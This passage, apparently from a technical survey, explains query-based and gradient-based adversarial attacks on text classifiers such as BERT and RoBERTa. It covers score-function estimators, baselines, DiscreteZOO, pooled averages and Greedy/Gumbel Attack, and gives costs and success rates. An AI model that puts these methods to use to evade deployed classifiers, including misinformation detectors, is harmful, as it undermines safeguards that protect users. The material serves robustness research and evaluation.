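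For each sentence, DILMA samples real tokens with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, evaluates the loss, and backpropagates into the language model. Updating only the model's last layers worked better than updating the whole model. At each iteration, DILMA samples several sentences. Among those that fool the substitute classifier, it picks the one with the fewest edits and tries it on the target.

RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94% to 57% without the edit-distance term and to 53% with it. Sampling from the language model without adjusting its weights lowered accuracy to 72%, so the gradient accounted for roughly half of the drop. On AG News, accuracy fell from 95% to 82% without the edit-distance term and to 86% with it. These attacks depend on both the gradient estimate and the substitute's similarity to the target, so either could cause a failure.

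A small estimated edit distance did not prevent changes in meaning. In one example, "flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy", which reverses the review's judgement. In another, a complaint about a rehash of every "gangster movie" became one about a rehash of every "good film". The substitute classifier and the distance model can supply gradients for such edits, but neither measures whether a human reader would still give the sentence its original label.

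## Estimating a gradient from queries alone

The relaxed attacks all need a backward pass through the target classifier or a substitute. A black-box attacker without a good substitute can still estimate the gradient of the expected score. They sample texts from the token distribution, query the target on each one, and shift probability towards tokens that appear in high-scoring texts. This estimate is unbiased but very noisy, so the attacker needs many queries or a way to reduce the variance.

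### The score-function estimator

As in GBDA, the attacker computes the token probabilities πᵢⱼ from a table Θ with the softmax. Write P(x) for the probability of sampling the text x, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The expected score is then

F(Θ) = Σₓ P(x) S(x).

Only P depends on Θ, so differentiating F requires no derivative of S. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, which gives

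∂F/∂Θᵢⱼ = Σₓ S(x) ∂P(x)/∂Θᵢⱼ = Σₓ P(x) S(x) ∂log P(x)/∂Θᵢⱼ.

The last expression is an average over sampled texts. For softmax probabilities, the derivative of log P(x) is simple. It is 1 − πᵢⱼ if x has token j at position i, and −πᵢⱼ if it has any other token there. The attacker therefore does the following:

1. Sample K texts from the token distribution and query the classifier on each.
2. For every token j at every position i, compute the weight w = (1 if the text has j at i, else 0) − πᵢⱼ.
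3. Multiply each text's attack score by its weight, and average over the K texts.

The average is unbiased for any K. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists several names for the method, including the likelihood ratio method and REINFORCE. In the method's usual name, "score function" is the statistical term for the derivative of log P and is unrelated to the attack score.

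The gradient estimate uses only the value of the score S, so the classifier can contain steps with no derivative, such as a spell-checker. The attacker submits an ordinary string, so the measured score reflects any change the tokeniser makes to the sampled tokens.

In an earlier example, the first character is `a` with probability 0.9 and `c` with probability 0.1, the second is always `a`, and the straight-through estimator has the wrong sign. The score-function estimator returns 0 × (−0.1) = 0 when it draws `aa` and −3 × 0.9 = −2.7 when it draws `ca`. Its average over draws is −0.27, the exact gradient for `c`. But on average nine out of ten draws return 0, and the attacker has to draw `c` to learn that it is a bad choice.

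### How noisy one draw is

Suppose all three characters are equally likely at both positions, and the attacker wants the gradient for b in first place. The mean score is 7/3 for texts that begin with b and 10/9 for all nine texts. The true gradient is b's probability times the difference, or 1/3 × 11/9 = 11/27 (about 0.41). A single draw gives one of the values in the third column below. The last column uses the same weights but subtracts the mean of 10/9 from each score first.

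| Text drawn | Weight for b in first place | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa, ab or ac | −1/3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| ba | 2/3 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| bb | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| bc | 2/3 | 2.67 | 1.93 |
| ca | −1/3 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| cb | −1/3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| cc | −1/3 | −2.00 | −1.63 |

Both columns average 11/27 over the nine texts. Without the subtraction, the variance of one draw is 1040/729 (about 1.43), so the standard deviation is 1.19, almost three times the gradient. Much of this noise comes from the second character, which the attacker draws at the same time. For example, the estimate from bc is four times the estimate from ba.

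The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. The attacker needs about 860 draws to bring it down to 10% of the gradient. Subtracting the mean lowers the variance to 620/729 (about 0.85) and the number of draws to about 512. With only nine texts to choose from, an attacker would instead query all nine and get the exact gradient, so the useful part of this comparison is the 40% saving in draws.

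An optimiser can also work with much rougher estimates. With 32 draws and the mean subtracted, the standard error is about 0.16, which is usually small enough for the estimate to have the right sign.

### Baselines

The number subtracted from the scores is called a baseline. It does not change the average estimate, because the weight averages zero, and so does the weight times any constant. The weight averages zero because a text has token j at position i with probability πᵢⱼ, and the weight subtracts that probability.

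Without a baseline, adding a constant to every score changes the noise in the gradient estimate. Adding 10 to every score in the small classifier would leave the best text and the gradient unchanged, but it would raise the variance of one draw from 1.43 to 31.3, and the attacker would need almost 19,000 draws for the same precision. Subtracting the mean removes this effect. Subtracting 31/18 instead would be slightly better here, lowering the variance to 0.77, but the best constant differs from token to token.

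An attacker rarely knows the true mean, but the other texts in the batch provide an estimate. Kool et al. (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, recommend drawing several samples per input for this reason. The leave-one-out baseline for text k is the average score of the other K − 1 texts. Writing Sₖ and wₖ for the score and weight of text k, the estimate is

(1/K) Σₖ (Sₖ − average of the other scores) · wₖ.

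The other texts are independent of text k, so this estimate is unbiased. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives an equivalent form that is easier to program:

(1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (Sₖ − S̄) · wₖ,

where S̄ is the average of all K scores. For example, suppose the attacker draws bc, which scores 4, and ca, which scores −3. The leave-one-out terms are 7 × 2/3 and −7 × (−1/3), and their average is 3.5. In the second form, S̄ is 0.5, the terms are 3.5 × 2/3 and −3.5 × (−1/3), and their sum is again 3.5.

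Estimating the baseline adds noise, which matters in small batches. In the small classifier, the variance per draw is 1.43 without a baseline. With the leave-one-out baseline, it is 2.37 for two draws, 1.36 for four and 0.90 for 32, so the baseline reduces the variance here only with four or more draws.

### When a baseline adds bias

The mean S̄ includes each text's own score, so subtracting it and dividing by K rather than K − 1 biases the estimate. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this multiplies the average estimate by (K − 1)/K. With two draws, the estimate is half the true gradient on average. The bias is mostly harmless because it shrinks every entry equally, and a larger step size makes up for it.

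Other baselines that depend on the sampled text can distort the gradient estimate more. Suppose the attacker subtracts the mean score of all texts with the same first character as the sample. This mean is 0 for a, 7/3 for b and 1 for c. Subtracting it removes everything the first character contributes, so the estimated gradient at the first position averages zero for every character, and the attacker can't learn from it to prefer b to a.

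The same baseline is unbiased for the second position because the attacker draws the two characters independently. For c in that position, it lowers the variance of one draw from 2.19 to 1.06, while the overall mean lowers it to 1.37. When positions are independent, a baseline can use any part of the text without adding bias, except the token whose probability the attacker is adjusting.

### Rare tokens and repeated texts

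A sampled text gives direct information about a token only if it contains that token. If a token has probability π, the number of draws needed for a given relative precision grows roughly as 1/π. GBDA's starting point would therefore be a poor choice for this estimator. It sets the original token's entry in Θ to 12, so each of BERT's roughly 30,000 alternatives appears at a given position about once in 190,000 draws.

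Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, used the estimator to choose prompt tokens for models such as GPT-3 through queries alone. Even with the mean score as a baseline, large vocabularies made the optimisation unstable, and it sometimes diverged, so they kept between 50 and 200 candidate tokens. An attacker on a text classifier can also shorten the list, for instance by allowing only synonyms.

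A concentrated distribution also wastes queries on duplicates. With GBDA's other starting value, 15, about 69% of the draws for a 40-token text are the unchanged text. Storing known scores avoids repeating these queries. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling Without Replacement*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) derive an unbiased estimator that never draws the same sample twice. In the small classifier, nine such draws would cover every text.

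### Learning from scratch on each text

Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, apply the estimator to one text at a time. Their attack keeps a probability distribution over the words in the text and, for each word, another over its permitted substitutes. All the distributions start out uniform. In each round, the attack samples up to 25% of the words and replaces them one by one, querying the classifier after each replacement. It stops as soon as the label changes. Otherwise it uses the drops in the classifier's confidence to update the probabilities and starts another round.

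This approach needs no training beforehand. On AG News, it averaged 78 queries per text when attacking XLNet, a transformer classifier, while a genetic algorithm with the same candidate words averaged 640. Its advantage over a greedy search that used synonyms was smaller, at 153 queries to 173. Zang and colleagues also report that it succeeded more often than the other searches.

The attack has little opportunity to learn from so few queries. A 20-word text allows five replacements per round, so 80 queries allow 16 updates. The methods it is compared with also search differently, so the comparison does not show how much the updates help, apart from random sampling and early stopping.

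The same method works when the classifier returns only a label, but the reward is then −1 for every failed replacement. Since the attack stops at the first success, every update uses the same reward, and subtracting the mean would reduce all the updates to zero. Without a baseline, each update makes the failed choices a little less likely, so the attack gradually shifts to untried choices. Zang and colleagues improve on this by starting from probabilities learned on a substitute classifier that returns scores.

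### Training a generator

An attacker with many texts to alter can instead train one network to rewrite all of them. The network outputs the token probabilities, and backpropagation carries the score-function estimate from those probabilities to the network's weights. The attacker needs derivatives of their own network but none of the target. If the network generates one token at a time, each token's probability depends on the earlier ones. The estimator still works, but log P is the sum of these conditional log-probabilities.

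Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a recurrent network called AEG, which can replace whole words or misspell them. They first trained it on 5 million pairs of paraphrases, some with added misspellings. They then rewarded it for lowering the target classifier's probability for the correct class, with smaller rewards for staying close to the original in meaning and spelling.

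Their baseline is the reward for the text that AEG produces when it always picks the most probable token. That text does not depend on the random draw, so the baseline adds no bias, but it requires a second query for each update. (The printed loss uses the log-probability of this text where the derivation requires that of the sampled text, which is probably a misprint.)

In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) started from T5, a transformer already trained to paraphrase. A paraphrase earns a reward that grows with the drop in the target's confidence, but earns nothing if automatic checks find that it contradicts the original, strays too far in meaning or length, or is ungrammatical. For each original text, the baseline is the average reward of 48 paraphrases from the previous evaluation round. These are separate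 from the new draw, so the baseline adds no bias. The researchers do introduce some bias by sampling training paraphrases only from the most probable tokens, those that make up 95% of the probability, because the estimator requires samples from the full distribution.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes individual tokens and uses a trained network only to suggest the replacements. The network is BERT with all but about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million weights frozen. In training, it fills randomly chosen positions, and the reward is the classifier's confidence in the correct class on the original text minus its confidence on the altered text. The attack has no explicit baseline, but the confidence on the original text acts as one because it is the same for every draw. Each training text provides only one sample, but the noise averages out over many texts because they all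 update the same weights.

At attack time, RL-ATTACK removes or masks each token to find which ones affect the classifier most. It then tries up to 40 suggestions at each of the three most important positions and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence most.

The table compares each network before and after this training. The first group gives the target's accuracy on altered texts, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. TREC contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they need.

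| Attack and data | Before training | After training | Queries per text after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy under attack** | | | |
| AEG, film reviews (IMDB) | 55.7% | 18.5% | not reported |
| AEG, AG News | 59.2% | 24.8% | not reported |
| RL-ATTACK, SNLI | 5.7% | 2.0% | 13 |
| RL-ATTACK, MNLI matched | 3.0% | 0.9% | 15 |
| RL-ATTACK, MNLI mismatched | 2.1% | 0.8% | 16 |
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
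| T5 paraphraser, film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 14.5% | 85.5% | 48 |
| T5 paraphraser, financial news | 11.3% | 88.1% | 48 |
| T5 paraphraser, TREC | 42.2% | 95.8% | 48 |

Training matters a lot for the two generators, because an ordinary paraphrase seldom changes a classifier's answer. It matters much less for RL-ATTACK, where BERT's suggestions already reduce accuracy to 6% or less without it. Most of that attack's strength therefore comes from choosing important positions and testing candidates. Training also reduced the average number of queries from 18 to 13 on SNLI, but on matched MNLI the average rose from 14 to 15.

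The T5 results are for the best of three training runs, as judged on separate validation texts, except for TREC, where they are averages over three. Results varied widely between runs. (The paper's running text also gives lower success rates, 61.9% for film reviews and 82.0% for financial news, than its tables.)

Some of the successful rewrites also change the meaning. For financial news, three of the paper's authors judged altered texts without knowing which attack had produced them, and found that 59% of the trained paraphraser's successes kept the original sentiment, compared with 50% for the strongest search attack. In one film review, the model kept the complaint about unlikable characters but added "but there is something", which softens the criticism. Similar phrases recurred across many reviews. The reward encourages this because a phrase that lowers the classifier's confidence on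 many texts earns more than a change that suits only one.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy obtained a better result with AEG. Crowd workers gave the text its original label in 94.6% of judgements on 100 successful rewrites.

### Training queries and attack queries

The table's query counts per text exclude training. At attack time, the T5 paraphraser compares well with searches that start over on each text. On Rotten Tomatoes, it reached 85.5% with 48 queries, while TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, reached 67.7% with 52. The strongest search reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries on average.

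Training requires far more queries than that. The film-review data has 2,972 training texts and 367 validation texts. In each pass through the data, the method scores one new paraphrase of every training text for the weight updates, then 48 paraphrases of every training and validation text for the baseline and for monitoring progress. That takes about 163,000 queries per pass, and training can run for up to 100 passes. The trained model uses 928 fewer queries per attacked text than the strongest search, so it takes about 176 attacked texts to offset the queries used in each pass. Offsetting 20 passes would take about 3,500 texts.

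These queries take only computing time when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. Roth and colleagues report 4 to 64 hours on one GPU. Chen and colleagues leave training queries out of their counts because they train on cheap offline models. Querying an online service can be prohibitively expensive. Zang and colleagues paid about $0.20 per 100 queries for Microsoft's sentiment service, and each query took about a second. At those rates, a single pass through the film-review data would cost about $330 and take 45 hours if queries were sent one at a time.

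The target's owner can also change it. XARELLO is an attack that uses reinforcement learning to reduce later queries to a misinformation classifier. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) points out that an attacker may not be able to train this way if the owner updates the classifier often.

Searches that require no training now need fewer queries too. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports 60 queries for a greedy search on Rotten Tomatoes and 49 to 54 for an improved one. On the longer IMDB reviews, the improved search lowered the average number of queries from 425 to 362, with a success rate of 98%. An evaluator with a few hundred texts would probably do better to use such a search than to train a generator.

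### DiscreteZOO

Attackers can also use queries to estimate the gradient with respect to the embedding. In attacks on images, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) does this by changing the pixels slightly and measuring how the output changes. Tokens can't be changed slightly, so in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) replaced random noise with steps to neighbouring tokens in their DiscreteZOO attack.

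The attacker cannot see the target's embedding matrix, so DiscreteZOO uses a public set of word vectors as a surrogate. For the current token t, it samples a set N of nearby tokens k and queries the classifier with each one in place of t. It then moves the surrogate vector to

e_new = e_t + λ · (1/|N|) Σₖ [(S(k) − S(t)) / ‖e_k − e_t‖] · uₖ,

where S(k) is the score with token k in place, λ is the step size and uₖ is the direction from t to k, scaled to length 1. The term in square brackets is the change in score per unit of distance. DiscreteZOO rounds the new vector to the nearest token by angle and keeps that token only if the score does not fall. If one of the sampled neighbours already changes the label, the attack stops there.

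This method assumes that the score is smooth, and that a smooth transformation connects the surrogate vectors to the target's own embeddings. Even if both assumptions hold, the neighbours may be too far away to estimate the local slope from. At aa in the small classifier, the change per unit of distance is 1 towards b and (−3 − 0)/3 = −1 towards c. The two cancel, so the estimated direction is zero and the text stays at aa, even though the true slope there is 2. Yet ba scored higher in the queries already made, so an attacker who kept the best text seen so far would have made progress.

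Berger and colleagues compared DiscreteZOO with other searches on BERT classifiers. The table gives the results for film reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets. The strict rules require each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9. They also set a minimum similarity for the whole sentence. The looser rules lower both similarity minimums to 0.7.

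| Attack | Strict rules | Looser rules | No rules | Words changed, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4% (33) | 60.5% (66) | 97.9% (119) | 17.8% |
| Important words first, candidates tested | 17.8% (30) | 78.2% (67) | 99.6% (154) | 16.6% |
| Greedy search | 20.6% (35) | 84.6% (209) | 100% (1,112) | 9.2% |
| Random words, repeated | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) | 37.5% |
| Farthest permitted word | 12.3% (5) | 36.1% (8) | 78.3% (11) | 27.1% |

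The random attack picks a word and a replacement at random, keeps the change if the score does not fall, and continues until the label changes or the queries run out. It did about as well as DiscreteZOO with far fewer queries, but it altered many more words and may change the same word repeatedly. An attack that chose the farthest permitted word as the replacement, without using the classifier to make that choice, still succeeded on 78% of the reviews when there were no rules.

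Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is too easy and its rules too strict to reveal differences between search methods. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 neighbours, so an attack can try every permitted replacement and doesn't need a gradient.

DiscreteZOO did worse under the looser rules, which leave more choice. The attack in the second row, which tests candidates directly, succeeded on 78% of the reviews, compared with 60.5% for DiscreteZOO. Both attacks start with the words that matter most to the classifier, and both used about 67 queries. On SNLI with the looser rules, DiscreteZOO also succeeded less often than the random attack, 81.7% compared with 84.5%. These results are evidence against this particular estimator, but they provide little evidence about score-function methods, which do not rely on distances between embeddings.

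Later attacks have used similar ideas against classifiers that return only a label. According to *OASIS* (2026), LeapAttack uses finite differences to find gradient-like directions for choosing positions and synonyms. *SEP-Attack* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind still need many queries. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on SNLI, LeapAttack used 1,000 queries per text and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 1.3%. RL-ATTACK, which has access to the classifier's confidence, lowered it to 2.0% with 13 queries per text.

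## Averaging over samples that share a token or a mask

The score-function estimator computes a gradient from sampled texts by giving each text a weight for every token. An attacker can get the same information more simply by grouping the texts by their token at a given position and comparing the groups' average scores. These conditional averages need only queries, and because they measure whole substitutions, they avoid the curvature error of gradients taken at the embedding. However, they average a token's effect over many surrounding texts, and this average may differ from the token's effect in the text under test.

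### Why an average is a derivative

The expected score of the small classifier is the sum of pᵢqⱼS(ij) over all nine texts, where pᵢ and qⱼ are the probabilities of the first and second characters. Collecting the terms by first character gives

F = p_a m_a + p_b m_b + p_c m_c, with m_b = q_a S(ba) + q_b S(bb) + q_c S(bc)

and similar formulas for m_a and m_c. Here m_b is the average score of texts that begin with b. It does not depend on p, because the attacker draws the two characters independently. F is therefore linear in p, and its derivative with respect to p_b is m_b. The same argument works for any number of positions:

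∂F/∂πᵢᵥ = the average score of sampled texts that have token v at position i.

This is an exact identity, even though the score itself may be a very irregular function of the text.

In combinatorial optimisation, F is called the multilinear extension. Bian, Buhmann and Krause (2020) give the two-valued case in *Continuous Submodular Function Maximization*, where each item is either in a set or out of it. The partial derivative for an item is the average value of random sets that contain it, minus the average value of those that do not. Sahin, Bian and colleagues (2020) extend this to positions with more than two values in *From Sets to Multisets*. Their worked example has two positions and three values, like the small classifier. They drop one probability per position because the probabilities add up to 1, so each derivative is one value's average minus that of a reference value. Both papers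 study functions with diminishing returns, but the identity holds for any score.

### One pool for every token

To estimate all the averages at once, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a pool of K texts from the token distribution and query the classifier once on each.
2. For every token at every position, average the scores of the texts that have that token there.
3. Subtract the mean score of the whole pool from each average.

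The subtraction is needed because probabilities must add up to 1, so giving more to b means taking some from the other characters. If the attacker makes room by scaling down all the existing probabilities by the same factor, the expected score rises at the rate m_b − F.

With all characters equally likely, the true values in the small classifier are as follows. The overall mean is 10/9.

| | a | b | c |
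|---|---|---|---|
| First position, average | 0 | 2.33 | 1 |
| First position, minus the mean | −1.11 | 1.22 | −0.11 |
| Second position, average | −0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Second position, minus the mean | −1.78 | −0.44 | 2.22 |

The result is closely related to the score-function estimate. If that estimate uses the pool's mean as its baseline and divides by K, it equals

(the group's share of the pool) × (the group's average − the pool's average).

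For example, in the earlier pool of two texts, bc scored 4 and ca scored −3. The group with b in first place makes up half of the pool, and its average is 3.5 above the pool's, so the estimate is 1.75. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K doubles this to 3.5, the unbiased estimate from the previous section.

The two methods therefore use the same information but weight rare tokens differently. The score-function estimate multiplies a rare token's difference by the token's small share of the pool, so one text that scores well by chance has little effect. The conditional average leaves the difference at full size, which makes it easier to compare with other tokens' differences but very noisy if only a few texts contain the token.

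### What the averages hide

Choosing the token with the highest average at each position gives bc, which scores 4. That is enough to change the label, but cc scores 6. The method misses cc because the average for c in first place combines that 6 with scores of −3 and 0, which hides the fact that c is the best first token when the second is c, though it is the worst when the second is a.

The attacker can find cc by raising the probability of c in the second position and sampling again. If a and b remain equally likely there, c overtakes b in the first position once the probability of c in the second exceeds 0.6. Alternatively, the attacker can regroup the existing pool by pairs of characters, which takes no new queries but makes the groups much smaller. A pool of 300 texts has about 33 texts for each pair in the small classifier, while a pool of 7,000 texts over a 70-character alphabet has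 between one and two.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of changes is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a convex output. They also show that a greedy search, which changes one position at a time, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score if the changes have diminishing returns, meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than it would have before them. They prove that this condition holds for a simplified convolutional network and for a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number.

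The small classifier does not have this property. From aa, changing only the first character raises the score by at most 1, and changing only the second cannot raise it, but changing both can raise it by 6. Greedy search still reaches bc, which has two thirds of the highest score, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Independent and paired draws

Suppose the attacker has 100 texts that begin with b and 100 that begin with c, with independent and uniformly random second characters. The true averages differ by 4/3. Individual scores have a variance of 14/9 in the b group and 14 in the c group, so the standard error of the difference is √((14/9 + 14)/100) = 0.39. The b group is therefore ahead by about 3.4 standard errors.

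The attacker could instead draw 100 second characters and query each one twice, once after b and once after c. The difference within a pair is 4, 2 or −2, depending on whether the second character is a, b or c. Its variance is 56/9, so the standard error falls to 0.25 and b is ahead by 5.3 standard errors. Independent groups would need 250 texts each to reach the same standard error.

Pairing helps because the two texts in a pair differ only in the token under test, so effects that do not involve that token cancel out. A long text has many such effects. But each pair provides information about only one position.

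Researchers in data valuation, who estimate how much each training example contributes to a model, face the same choice. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) states a principle of maximum sample reuse, which is that every sampled subset should update every estimate. It notes that estimators built from paired differences cannot meet this principle. However, *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) observes that paired differences greatly reduce variance when there are few items.

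### The cost of a pool

With a 70-character alphabet and uniform sampling, a pool of 7,000 texts has about 100 texts for each character at each position. This holds for any text length, because every sampled text belongs to one group at each position. If the attacker instead sampled 100 texts separately for each character at each position, a 200-character text would need 200 × 70 × 100 = 1.4 million queries. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) finds the same reduction in data valuation, where pooling reduces the number of samples by a factor of n for n items.

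Group sizes in a pool are random. With an expected size of 100, most groups have between 80 and 120 texts. The number of groups, 14,000 here, is a more serious problem. Even if no character had any effect, the highest group average would probably be about four standard errors above the mean. The attacker should therefore test the leading tokens on new texts before relying on them.

A larger vocabulary requires a pool with more queries. With 30,000 word pieces and 100 texts per group, a pool takes 3 million queries. These would cost about $6,000 at the price Zang and colleagues paid for a commercial sentiment service, compared with $14 for the 70-character pool. Restricting each position to 50 candidates would reduce the pool to 5,000 queries.

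### Summing one position exactly

Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla, in *Local Expectation Gradients for Black Box Variational Inference* (2015), combine exact calculation with sampling. Their method draws one complete text, which they call the pivot. At each position, it then tries every token while keeping the rest of the pivot fixed, and adds up the results using the token probabilities. For softmax probabilities, the estimate for token v is

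πᵥ × (the score with v in place − the probability-weighted average over all tokens in that place).

In the small classifier, the estimate for b in first place depends only on which second character the pivot has:

| Second character | Score with a, b, c in first place | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 1, −3 | 0.56 |
| b | 0, 2, 0 | 0.44 |
| c | 0, 4, 6 | 0.22 |

The average is 11/27, the exact gradient, and every draw has the right sign. The variance is 14/729, compared with 1040/729 for a plain score-function draw. Each draw takes three queries, so an attacker who wants a standard error of 10% needs 12 draws, which is about 36 queries instead of 860.

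If a position's contribution simply adds to that of the rest of the text, a single draw gives the exact gradient for that position. All the remaining variance in the table comes from the interaction term z₁z₂.

One pivot can serve every position, but covering all n positions takes 1 + n(V − 1) queries. For 200 positions and 70 characters, that is 13,801 queries, about the same as an exact search over all single substitutions. A pool of that size would contain about 197 texts for every token at every position. To beat the pool, the pivot estimate must have a variance more than 13,801 times lower than that of a single score-function draw. In the small classifier, the variance is 44 times lower than with the mean as a baseline, and covering both positions takes only five queries, so the pivot method is clearly better there.

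Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla tested this trade-off on a model that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 7s. The model has 785 uncertain weights, and they used five values of each weight to approximate its average. The score-function method had much higher variance with the same 3,925 function evaluations per gradient. The result could be different for a text classifier with strong interactions between distant words.

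Even one exact sum over a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation. *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (Liu, Regier and colleagues, 2019; a different Liu from the lead designer of ReinMax) sums exactly over the most probable values and samples from the rest. This leaves the average estimate unchanged and multiplies the variance by at most the probability of the values left to sampling. In the paper's test with three binary variables, one of the eight combinations had nearly all the probability, and calculating its term exactly removed almost all the variance.

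An attack would gain less from this, because most of the probability starts on the original text, whose score the attacker already knows. With GBDA's starting distribution, for example, even if the attack sampled only from the alternatives at a position, each one would come up only about once in 30,000 draws.

### How close to stay to the original text

Uniform sampling is a poor choice for most real texts. A random string of 200 characters from a 70-character alphabet matches the original in only about three places and contains few real words, so the averages describe how the classifier treats gibberish.

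The attacker can keep samples closer to the original text by changing each position with a small probability ε. The table shows the small classifier's conditional averages for samples around aa, where a changed character is equally likely to become b or c.

| ε | b first | c first | b second | c second | Share of the pool with each substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Near 0 |
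| 0.1 | 1.2 | −2.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 2/3 (uniform) | 2.33 | 1 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 33% |

As ε shrinks, the averages approach the exact scores of ba, ca, ab and ac, but the groups become very small. With a larger ε, the averages show that c in second place can help once the first character has also changed. Neither the gradient at aa nor an exact search over single substitutions can show this.

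For a 200-character text with ε = 0.05, each sample has about ten changes. A pool of 13,800 texts then contains each possible substitution about ten times, always mixed with other changes. The same number of queries would give the exact score of each substitution made alone in the original text. Exact search is therefore better for an attacker who may change only one character. Sampling is more useful when the attacker plans several changes and wants to know which tokens work well in combination.

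### Masking positions

An attacker can avoid the large number of groups by first finding which positions matter and choosing the new tokens later. To find these positions, the attacker only needs to compare texts in which a position is masked with texts in which it keeps its original token. The mask can be a special token or the padding symbol. The deletion score of a position is the change in the classifier's output when the attacker masks only that position, so it takes one query per position.

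Pooling also works with masks. If the attacker masks each position with probability one half, a pool of 200 texts has about 100 masked and 100 unmasked examples for every position, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The estimate for a position is the average value for the masked texts minus the average for the unmasked ones. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) gives the same formula for estimating an item's Banzhaf value, which is the average change from adding the item to a random subset of the others.

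Suppose the small classifier has a mask with the value 4/3, as in the earlier example. Masking the first position of aa gives a score of 0.89, masking the second gives 0, and masking both gives 2.67. The deletion scores are therefore 0.89 and 0, which suggests that the second position does not matter. The pooled estimates are 1.78 and 0.89, because they include the text with both positions masked. For a 200-character text, both methods take about 200 queries, but the pooled texts have half their characters masked, and the classifier's response to them may have little to do with its response to the original.

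### Greedy Attack

The deletion scores in Greedy Attack come from simplifying a conditional average. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) first choose up to k positions, then choose what to put there. In the first stage, they look for the positions whose masking is most likely to change the label. Testing every combination would take too many queries, so they draw k positions independently from a probability distribution over positions. If one draw is position i, the probability of success is an average over the other draws.

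Yang and colleagues' journal version (2020) replaces this average with a lower bound, the result of masking only position i. The bound holds because the other picks could all be position i as well, so the best distribution for them must do at least as well. The attacker can measure the bound with one query, but it leaves out any benefit from masking several positions together. In the small classifier, the second position gets no credit under this bound, just as under the deletion score.

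For a text of d positions, the attack then runs as follows:

1. Mask each position in turn and query the classifier.
2. Keep the k positions where masking makes a change of label most likely.
3. Go through these positions one by one. At each, query every permitted replacement and keep the one most likely to change the label.

This takes d + kV queries, where V is the number of permitted replacements. The news texts in the study average about 279 characters and the alphabet has 69, so changing five characters takes about 279 + 5 × 69 = 624 queries.

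(Two equations in the 2018 preprint rank positions by one minus the probability of a changed label, which would select the least useful positions. The algorithm box in the same preprint ranks them by the probability itself, and the journal's equations agree with the box.)

In the small classifier, the attack ranks the first position above the second. It tries all three characters at the first position and chooses b, then tries all three at the second and chooses c. This finds bc, which changes the label. Because each replacement stays in the text while the attack chooses the next, the second stage takes some interactions into account.

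### Gumbel Attack

Greedy Attack needs hundreds of queries for every text, so Yang and colleagues also trained a faster alternative, Gumbel Attack, which uses one network to choose positions and another to choose replacements. At attack time, it fills the k highest-ranked positions with the highest-ranked replacements without querying the target.

The attack trains both networks through Gumbel-softmax mixtures at a temperature of 0.5. For the first network, it moves each position's embedding part of the way towards the mask's embedding. For the second, it mixes the replacement words' embeddings, as GBDA does. The attacker must therefore backpropagate through the target or a substitute during training, even though the paper lists the method as black-box. The preprint describes a version that learns from Greedy Attack's query results instead, which would work without gradients.

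Training was unstable on film reviews, where the preprint reports that gradients from the mixtures alone were too noisy for the second network, given the limited training data. The researchers therefore first trained that network on Greedy Attack's objective, using 1,000 texts.

### How the attacks compare

Yang and colleagues attacked three pre-transformer classifiers: a convolutional network for IMDB film reviews, a recurrent network for questions from Yahoo! Answers, and a character-level convolutional network for AG News. They compared their attacks with several simpler ones. Delete-1 masks the k positions with the highest deletion scores, and Saliency masks the k positions with the largest gradients. Projected FGSM picks positions at random and chooses the new words with the sign-matching rule of Papernot and colleagues. Saliency-FGSM applies the same rule at the positions with the largest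 gradients. DeepWordBug scores each position using the text before and after it.

With the same number of changes, Greedy Attack altered the most predictions on all three datasets. Gumbel Attack did well on film reviews but did worse than Saliency-FGSM on Yahoo! Answers. On AG News, Delete-1 came second and Gumbel Attack third.

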